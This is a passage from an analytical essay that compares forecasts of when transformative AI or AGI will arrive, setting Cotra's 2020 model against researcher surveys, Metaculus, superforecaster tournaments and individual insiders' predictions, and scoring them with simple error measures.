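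The median for the stronger question has moved much less in the past year. It was July 2032 in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), 2033 in February 2026 according to 80,000 Hours, and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March. These dates barely reflect the swing Wiblin describes over the winter, from gloom about AI agents to amazement at what Claude Opus 4.5 could do.

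### What researchers said

The AI Impacts surveys go to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. They had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Most of those invited didn't reply, so people with strong views about the future of AI may be overrepresented. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The table gives the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

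The researchers surveyed were predicting when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra pointed out in her 2020 report that this is a harder condition than TAI, because AI could transform the economy by working alongside people. Her date should therefore have been earlier than theirs even if she agreed with them completely. The surveys of 2016, 2018 and 2019 gave dates 10 to 18 years after hers, but some of that gap comes from the difference in definitions.

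The answers also depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but when the question was about the full automation of all occupations, the date was 2116. 80,000 Hours found this hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have expected people to keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines could do, but it seems more likely that many of them didn't compare their answers. They also gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, yet a 50% chance that it would outperform people at everything by 2047.

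A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a particular year. Those given a year tended to put the event later. A survey date is therefore a rough indication of opinion, and a difference of a few years between two groups means little if they were asked different questions.

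Changes in the answers to a repeated survey question are more informative. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. Those surveyed in 2023 said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it in 2023.

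Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in August 2022, before this shift, though she also loosened her definition of TAI. Researchers' forecast did not reach a similar date, 2042, until the December 2024 survey, and it was for a harder event.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and revised their forecasts over four stages. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that FRI tried bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay a prize for it.

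The tournament is the best available comparison for Cotra's inputs because three of its questions, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, give or imply figures for five of those inputs. The superforecasters also had two more years of evidence than Cotra did.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 |
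| Later doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the computation needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra did better on spending, since her forecast of $1 billion was much closer to the roughly $400 million that GPT-4.5's training run cost. The superforecasters' $35 million was for a year earlier, but doubling it to allow for the extra year would still leave it nearly six times too low, and developers passed their figure for 2030 five years early. Hadshar reports that many participants estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor.

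In the comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that even the 95th-percentile forecast for 2030 was only $250 million. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computation. Another commenter defended the forecasts as low but not ridiculous, since the participants made them before ChatGPT and Microsoft's larger investment.

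The superforecasters did better than Cotra's original report on two other inputs. Hadshar finds Cotra closer than the superforecasters on FLOP per dollar, but uses Cotra's corrected number from 2022, 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Cotra's original figure was too low, and lower than theirs. The superforecasters were also right to expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, although FRI had asked them only about image classifiers, and Cotra had deliberately lowered the rate for such systems to allow for the difficulty of TAI.

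Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model and left the computation needed for TAI unchanged. This moved the median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow so slowly. The median ranged from about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs to after 2100 with the most conservative. Hadshar's own best guesses, which were closer to Cotra's on spending and chip prices, gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2050.

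Kokotajlo objected that all this left out the most important input, the distribution for how much computation TAI needs. He said that replacing only Cotra's distribution, and keeping the rest of her numbers, gave him a median of about 2030. Superforecasters were not asked about that distribution, so the tournament can't show whether Cotra was better than they were at the hardest part of the problem.

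### One group, three different dates

The superforecasters' direct forecasts show how much the choice of event matters. Their median for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. 80,000 Hours says the superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus, but the question text in Hadshar's summary has Montezuma's Revenge instead of the robotics test. Metaculus's median on the same day was 2040, for what was probably the harder task.

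In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally profound. They gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, with TAI defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. They evidently thought a system could pass a set of tests without changing the economy much.

The growth question is the closest any group has come to forecasting Cotra's event. In 2020, she gave that event a 60% chance by about 2064, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The superforecasters' odds for the growth question, which used a slightly later year, were about 0.04 to 1, nearly 40 times lower. The question required actual growth, which regulation or slow adoption could delay even if software capable of producing it existed, but this explains only some of the gap and hardly all of it.

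The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with the higher chance they gave for 2070. The experts were even less consistent, giving 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. The exact percentages don't deserve much trust, but the superforecasters clearly thought such growth very unlikely.

### How the shorter forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's questions. AI did better than most participants had expected on three tests of language models, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and long-text comprehension. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given these outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively, while AI experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across these three questions and a fourth on the International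 Mathematical Olympiad, the average probabilities were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for AI experts.

The same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so a general doubt about new technology doesn't explain the errors. Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to a person's views on long-term risks.

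Individual participants also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This is mildly encouraging for Cotra, who relied on extending trends in chip prices and spending. But the program did well partly because many questions were about slow-changing things, and a few years of success doesn't show that the method works over thirty years.

An earlier experiment gave similar results. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through the company Hypermind and could win prize money for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%, close to their forecast for 2025.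 On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

Steinhardt's forecasters had money at stake and were predicting only a year ahead, but they still missed the MATH score by a wide margin. Such surprises were among Cotra's reasons for moving her median to 2040, although she gave them little weight.

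### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel gives later dates than Metaculus, partly because it uses a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be on sale and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. It can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that such a system exists before 2100. The panel's dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on this happening.

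Without that condition, the experts' median would be later. An overall probability of 50% requires the conditional forecast to reach

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% at around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

The panelists also had to predict what other panelists would say, and people might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error in reporting the answers to an earlier question of this kind and then corrected it, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

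The tournament experts' forecast of 2046 was for a chatbot that could also program and play a video game, while the panel experts' forecast of 2050 was for a system that could outperform top lawyers, accountants and engineers. The difference in dates therefore doesn't show that experts now expect AGI later.

The panel may still be underestimating near-term progress. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, FRI asked experts to predict the longest METR time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the predicted increase had happened before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, as the 50% horizon has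 done recently, it would go from three hours to eight in about half a year.

### Who was competing with whom

Cotra's 2050 forecast was not unusual among people who followed AI closely in 2020. The pooled median in LessWrong's *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), weighted by readers' votes, was June 2047. One contributor, Ethan Perez, gave a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing methods would produce AGI, most likely around 2029. He spread the other 75% over possible dates for unknown breakthroughs, with 15% after 2100. His numbers imply a median of about 2053, almost the same as the output of Cotra's model, though he did not use an estimate of the brain's computation.

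Most other people expected AGI much later or gave it no thought. Rohin Shah recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that between 2016 and 2020 the vast majority believed AGI was a long way off, and that their actions showed this even more clearly than their words. Cotra's forecast was earlier than theirs and those of the surveyed researchers.

Metaculus is the hardest forecast to compare with Cotra's. In August 2020, the median for its weaker question was 2032, 18 years before hers, and anyone who planned around that date would have been closer to most current forecasts. But the event in that question was much easier to achieve than TAI, and the median had risen to 2047 by October 2021. For the stronger question, the surviving evidence doesn't show whether the Metaculus median was earlier than Cotra's.

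The Metaculus community overlapped with the people who worried about AI risk. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus forecasters on these questions are unusually interested in AI. Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the weaker question, co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Perez used a Metaculus definition of AGI for his LessWrong forecast, and Astral Codex Ten, which many LessWrong users read, publicised the weaker question. One commenter on Leong's post suspected that alarm on LessWrong had contributed to the fall in April 2022.

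Forecasters who read the same posts tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them improves the average less than one might expect. If *n* people's errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

A median from hundreds of Metaculus users could easily reflect much less independent judgement than their number suggests. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between their forecasts, the 354 forecasters of April 2022 would be equivalent to about ten independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

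Even the superforecasters weren't fully independent of Cotra. Tournament teams cited her 2022 update as a reason for earlier dates, and one argued for deferring somewhat to her, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus because they had studied the subject longer. Most superforecasters evidently gave such arguments little weight. The researchers surveyed from 2016 to 2019 answered before her report existed, so their forecasts are the best independent comparison. They put a harder event 10 to 18 years later than her median.

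## Laboratory insiders and other individual forecasters

In 2020, some people building AI expected it to reach human level much sooner than Cotra expected TAI. They gave their dates in interviews, office votes and online arguments, usually without defining the event as carefully as she did. The table lists early dates to compare with her 2050 estimate, and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Stated | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Evidence |
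|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, DeepMind | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | His own written answers |
| 2017 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI kills everyone | Even odds by 1 January 2030 | A half-serious bet |
| 2020 | OpenAI staff | AGI | Half thought it likely by about 2035 | A journalist's report of a staff vote |
| Soon after Cotra's report | Daniel Kokotajlo | TAI | 50% by about 2030 | His recollection in 2025 |
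| Before ChatGPT | Dario Amodei | AGI | 2024 | Hearsay without a source |
| December 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI kills everyone | Perhaps 50% by late 2028 | A reader's interpretation of a tweet |

### Legg and the laboratories

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. His early date is the best documented. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg gave the figures in the table to LessWrong in 2011. He later told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier, so he held this view well before he had an AI company to promote.

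Like Cotra, he based his forecast partly on hardware. He predicted that computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would be commonplace by 2020, which was too optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he also considered how much work remained in neuroscience and AI.

The centre of Legg's forecast has changed less than the range around it. In the 2011 interview, he left a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050. At the end of that year, he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. That curve has a median of about 2027 and leaves a 10% chance of arrival after about 2036. Arrival in 2045 would fit the first forecast much better than the second.

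In December 2011, he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems it hadn't seen before. By the end of 2019, researchers had built learned systems for each ability, but apparently nobody had combined them all. Some readers of his interview thought that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, came close. If they are right, his eight-year forecast was about three years too early, which is a respectable result.

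Legg has kept the same date as it got closer. If he had spread his probability evenly between the dates he gave in his 2011 interview, and had since learned only that human-level AI hadn't arrived, his median would have moved to about 2033 by 2020 and to about 2040 by now. Instead, he was still defending a date around 2028 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he puts the chance at 50% that by 2028 an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. Either progress since 2011 has encouraged him or he is now forecasting an easier event, and probably both are true.

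*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They treated the vote mostly as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely, but half thought AGI was likely within 15 years. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, according to Fortune (2024). If the staff had that definition in mind, half of them thought something close to TAI was likely by 2035. Cotra gave TAI a 15% chance by 2036.

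The evidence for other insiders is weaker. One LessWrong commenter wrote that people at OpenAI and DeepMind had put AGI roughly in the second half of the 2020s and had correctly foreseen two years of rapid progress. The commenter was relying on memories of a talk, some interviews and perhaps a tweet, and listed only one written forecast, Legg's. The commenter added that Cotra and Paul Christiano, whose timelines were about 30 years, had foreseen the same progress. If both groups expected it, that progress is little help in choosing between forecasts of 2028 and 2050.

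Christiano and Dario Amodei advised Cotra on her report, so their views aren't fully independent of hers. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had heard that Amodei once expected AGI by 2024, but couldn't find a source and asked readers for one. Without better evidence, this claim shouldn't count for or against Amodei. He made his best-documented forecast in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

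### Kokotajlo's version of the model

Daniel Kokotajlo got an early date from Cotra's own spreadsheet. He called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought every discussion of them should start with it. He compared her framework to a climate model, and compared the alternatives to extending a temperature graph or polling people with vaguely related credentials. He also thought the framework assumed less than critics believed. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can put more probability on very high computing requirements and have those requirements fall as fast as data collection improves.

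Kokotajlo therefore objected to treating the model as one opinion among several. If the model gives one date and a trend in economic growth gives another, many people settle on a date in between. He thought they should instead put their other beliefs into a version of the model.

He disagreed with Cotra about the inputs. He thought TAI would require much less computation with 2020 algorithms than she estimated, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. He also preferred to forecast a "point of no return", after which people could no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. He recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to a value he considered more accurate and getting a median of about 2030.

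The hand calculation shows how much he had to change. On Cotra's forecasts for chips and spending, a developer can afford about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. Her rates of algorithmic progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 7 to 32 over ten years, depending on the anchor. For the median to fall in 2030, the requirement with 2020 algorithms must be between 6 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 to 500,000 times less than the medium-horizon anchor's median.

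If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's effective compute of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was already in that range in 2025. Developers would then have reached Kokotajlo's median requirement about five years early without producing TAI. He had given about a 50% chance that this much compute wouldn't be enough, so the result doesn't count heavily against him, but TAI in 2030 wouldn't show that his inputs had been right. However, he may have used a faster rate of algorithmic progress and a higher requirement, since he remembered changing every parameter.

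A critic in the discussion objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo should admit that "the intuition comes first and then you hunt around for parameters you like". Kokotajlo remembered instead that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure about the cause. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He said that intuitions are still central to his own work, and that a model helps him express, refine and sometimes change them.

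Another participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Drake's original inputs gave between 1,000 and 100 million, and astronomers have found no reliable evidence of any. The equation could be right even if those inputs are wrong, but it isn't much of a forecast until somebody can measure them, because it allows such different answers.

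The critic is right that the model can't settle the choice between 2030 and 2050, though it can show which beliefs that choice depends on. Kokotajlo had argued for his lower requirement in a series of posts, nearly all written before ChatGPT, so he didn't invent it afterwards to explain AI's fast progress. But nobody could check the requirement he chose, so his 2030 was about as much a judgement as Cotra's 2050.

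Kokotajlo later worked on governance at OpenAI, then left. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this level when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

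Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, and so accounts for roughly a third of his revision.

In his next update, in the summer of 2026, he preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. His median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that they would be 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrived:

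months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This gives the spring of 2028. The same formula would give 2030 if AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered something like a lower bound. It would give the second half of 2027 if AI made them 4 times as fast, the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey that April. The critic's complaint applies here too, but researchers can at least try to measure how fast programmers work today.

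These forecasts are for an easier event than TAI. AI Futures Project separately forecasts when AI will match or beat the leading experts at nearly all mental work, and its median dates for that also moved earlier by about a year and a half in the first update of 2026. The summer forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation wouldn't prove them wrong.

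### The dates Yudkowsky implied

Yudkowsky said Cotra's date was too late but gave no official date of his own. A participant in his 2025 discussion tried to infer one from a bet and a tweet. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he tweeted that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

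Such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028. The participant took a "fair chance" to mean 50%, which implies a median of late 2028, but admitted that this reading was generous and that both remarks were partly jokes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also described the odds Yudkowsky gave Caplan as not totally serious. The participant counted both remarks anyway, arguing that people who make only joking predictions shouldn't get an advantage over someone who writes a long report.

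Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong claims, and that he had said only in which direction Cotra was wrong. The participant didn't accept this. Yudkowsky had pushed back strongly against a 2050 date for AGI, calling people who believed it fools, and much less against people who expected AGI by 2027. To the participant, this suggested that Yudkowsky was confident of an early date.

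Yudkowsky said he had thought the title of Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* would damage the team's credibility when 2027 came. He hadn't complained because he expected that complaining would make no difference. Kokotajlo answered that the team had asked for Yudkowsky's advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have made a mistake.

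A claim about direction is easy to check, but it can't earn much credit. Saying that a median of 2050 is too late means putting the chance of arrival by then above 50%. On the logarithmic score, even someone certain of arrival by 2050 could beat Cotra's 50% by only one point. A median of 2028 is a much bolder forecast. If Yudkowsky didn't mean to make that forecast, it shouldn't count for or against him.

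He and Christiano did give probabilities for one event that has since happened. Before ChatGPT, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. Their logarithmic scores are:

Christiano: log₂(0.08) ≈ −3.64

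Yudkowsky: log₂(0.16) ≈ −2.64

Yudkowsky wins by one point because he gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, though both thought it unlikely. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have won by about 0.13 points. Christiano's forecast was the better one if the true chance, given what people could know at the time, was below about 12%.

Someone who had trusted both men equally about the pace of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. This modest change may not apply to TAI, because AI has progressed especially fast in subjects where answers are easy to check.

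Yudkowsky also claimed that superforecasters had given the gold medal a 1% chance. Another participant looked up what he took to be the source, FRI's 2022 tournament, and found that 2025 was the superforecasters' 5th-percentile date. So they had given it at least a 5% chance, not far below Christiano's figure.

### When the earlier date wins

Suppose that one person said 2028 in 2020 and another said 2050. The simplest way to compare them is to count how many years each is wrong by. The break-even date is then halfway between them:

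(2028 + 2050) ÷ 2 = 2039

A second way is to compare waiting times. The first forecaster expected to wait 8 years and the second expected to wait 30. They do equally well when the actual wait is as many times longer than 8 years as it is shorter than 30:

2020 + √(8 × 30) ≈ 2035.5

If TAI arrives in 2037, the forecast of 2028 will be closer in years, off by 9 rather than the 13 for the forecast of 2050. The ranking reverses if the forecasts are compared by the ratio of expected to actual waiting time. Counting from 2020, the actual wait of 17 years is 2.1 times the 8 years implied by the first forecast, while the 30 years implied by the second is only 1.8 times the actual wait. The two measures rank these forecasts differently only if TAI arrives between roughly 2035 and 2039.

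Waiting times are the better basis for most purposes, because a five-year error matters more in a forecast of 8 years than in one of 30. The participant who worked out Yudkowsky's dates seems to have reasoned similarly. They compared forecasts of AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for such AI would have been about 2056. They put the break-even date at 2037 without showing a calculation, but 2020 + √(8 × 36) gives the same year. They thought such AI was about 55% likely by 2037, so they considered Yudkowsky only very slightly ahead.

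Cotra's 2050 forecast does worse than the OpenAI staff's 2035. It is closer only if TAI arrives after about 2041, when error is measured as a ratio of waiting times, or after the middle of 2042, when error is measured in years.

All these comparisons leave out how confident each person was. They also measure every forecast from 2020, which is unfair to Legg because he named his date much earlier. He says he first made the prediction in 1999, when he expected human-level AI to take 29 years. If it arrives in 2036, it will have taken 37, and his error would be a factor of less than 1.3. Cotra's 30-year forecast of TAI would be off by a factor of almost 1.9 if TAI arrived in the same year.

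### Who gets remembered

With enough forecasters, somebody will be nearly right by luck. If 50 people each picked a year at random between 2015 and 2064, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one came within a year of the true date. People would then remember that forecaster's reasons and forget the other 49 forecasts.

Many people besides Legg predicted early dates. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, which covers all the public predictions its authors knew of, puts the median individual prediction in the 2030s. The recent surveys in the same collection gave dates between 2040 and 2050. People who volunteer a date seem to expect AI sooner than people who answer a survey. Some of the early predictions have already failed, including Moravec's date of 2010 and the 2020 date that Yudkowsky gave as a teenager.

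Hindsight is somewhat less of a concern with Legg, because he repeated his forecast for years when few people agreed with him and became well known for building AI rather than for predicting it. But people who start AI companies are more likely than others to think success is near. Legg also told TIME that he used to talk about how soon AGI could arrive to see how people reacted, because he valued comfort with ideas beyond the state of the art. If AI companies chose employees this way, the early dates in OpenAI's vote partly reflect whom the company hired.

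Insiders also have a financial interest in predicting early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that might soon automate most work. This doesn't explain Legg's original forecast, but it is a better reason to discount recent statements by executives. However, AI Futures Project notes that some researchers it respects at AI companies say the same things in private. The team gives their views a little weight. It argues that if nobody at these companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it happening, so the expectation among some of them must be at least weak evidence for it.

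Some insiders' forecasts can soon be checked. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said before leaving the company in 2024 that AGI would be possible in two to three years, according to The Decoder. That period ends in 2027, as does the period covered by Anthropic's forecast.

### Is Anthropic's forecast on course?

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work by itself on tasks that take weeks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. Anthropic sometimes suggested that the probability was above 50% and sometimes said only that such AI "could" arrive.

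Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turned this into testable criteria. Powerful AI should be able to take over AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work at most individual companies or laboratories, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The writer gave AI a 6% chance of meeting these criteria by early 2027. He also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what would have to happen before then, assuming steady progress without a sudden breakthrough.

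| Date | Speed of research engineers using AI | Length of engineering task AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI needs almost no human engineers | All or nearly all tasks |

By July 2026, the best models had METR time horizons of 12 to 24 hours. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's figure to estimate performance on engineering tasks inside AI companies, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or about one working day. On this measure, AI had reached the March stage four months late and would have to progress much faster to meet the rest of the schedule. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, so AI may have been further along.

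Estimates of speed are more favourable to Anthropic. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times falls between the March and June stages, and the average estimate of 4 times in Anthropic's April survey was ahead of schedule. But employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo thought the survey was probably biased upwards.

Redwood Research's sceptical trend has also turned out too slow. It implied that by the end of 2026 AI would have a METR horizon of about 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80%. Mythos passed the 3-hour mark by May. The 6% may have been somewhat low, but progress, though faster than that trend, is still much slower than Anthropic's date requires. Even Kokotajlo, who expects fast progress, puts the Automated Coder in 2028, which is a much easier target than powerful AI.

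Amodei's earlier forecast about programming was also too early. He had predicted that AI would write 90% of code some time between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI still wrote only about 80% of the code it merged. The Redwood writer thought the share of code was a poor measure, because Anthropic employees reported working only 20 to 40% faster at a time when Claude probably already wrote most of the code they committed.

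Anthropic's forecast now looks likely to fail. If the company meant a 50% chance, one miss would be only weak evidence that its forecasters are badly calibrated. Redwood Research would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work by the start of July 2027.
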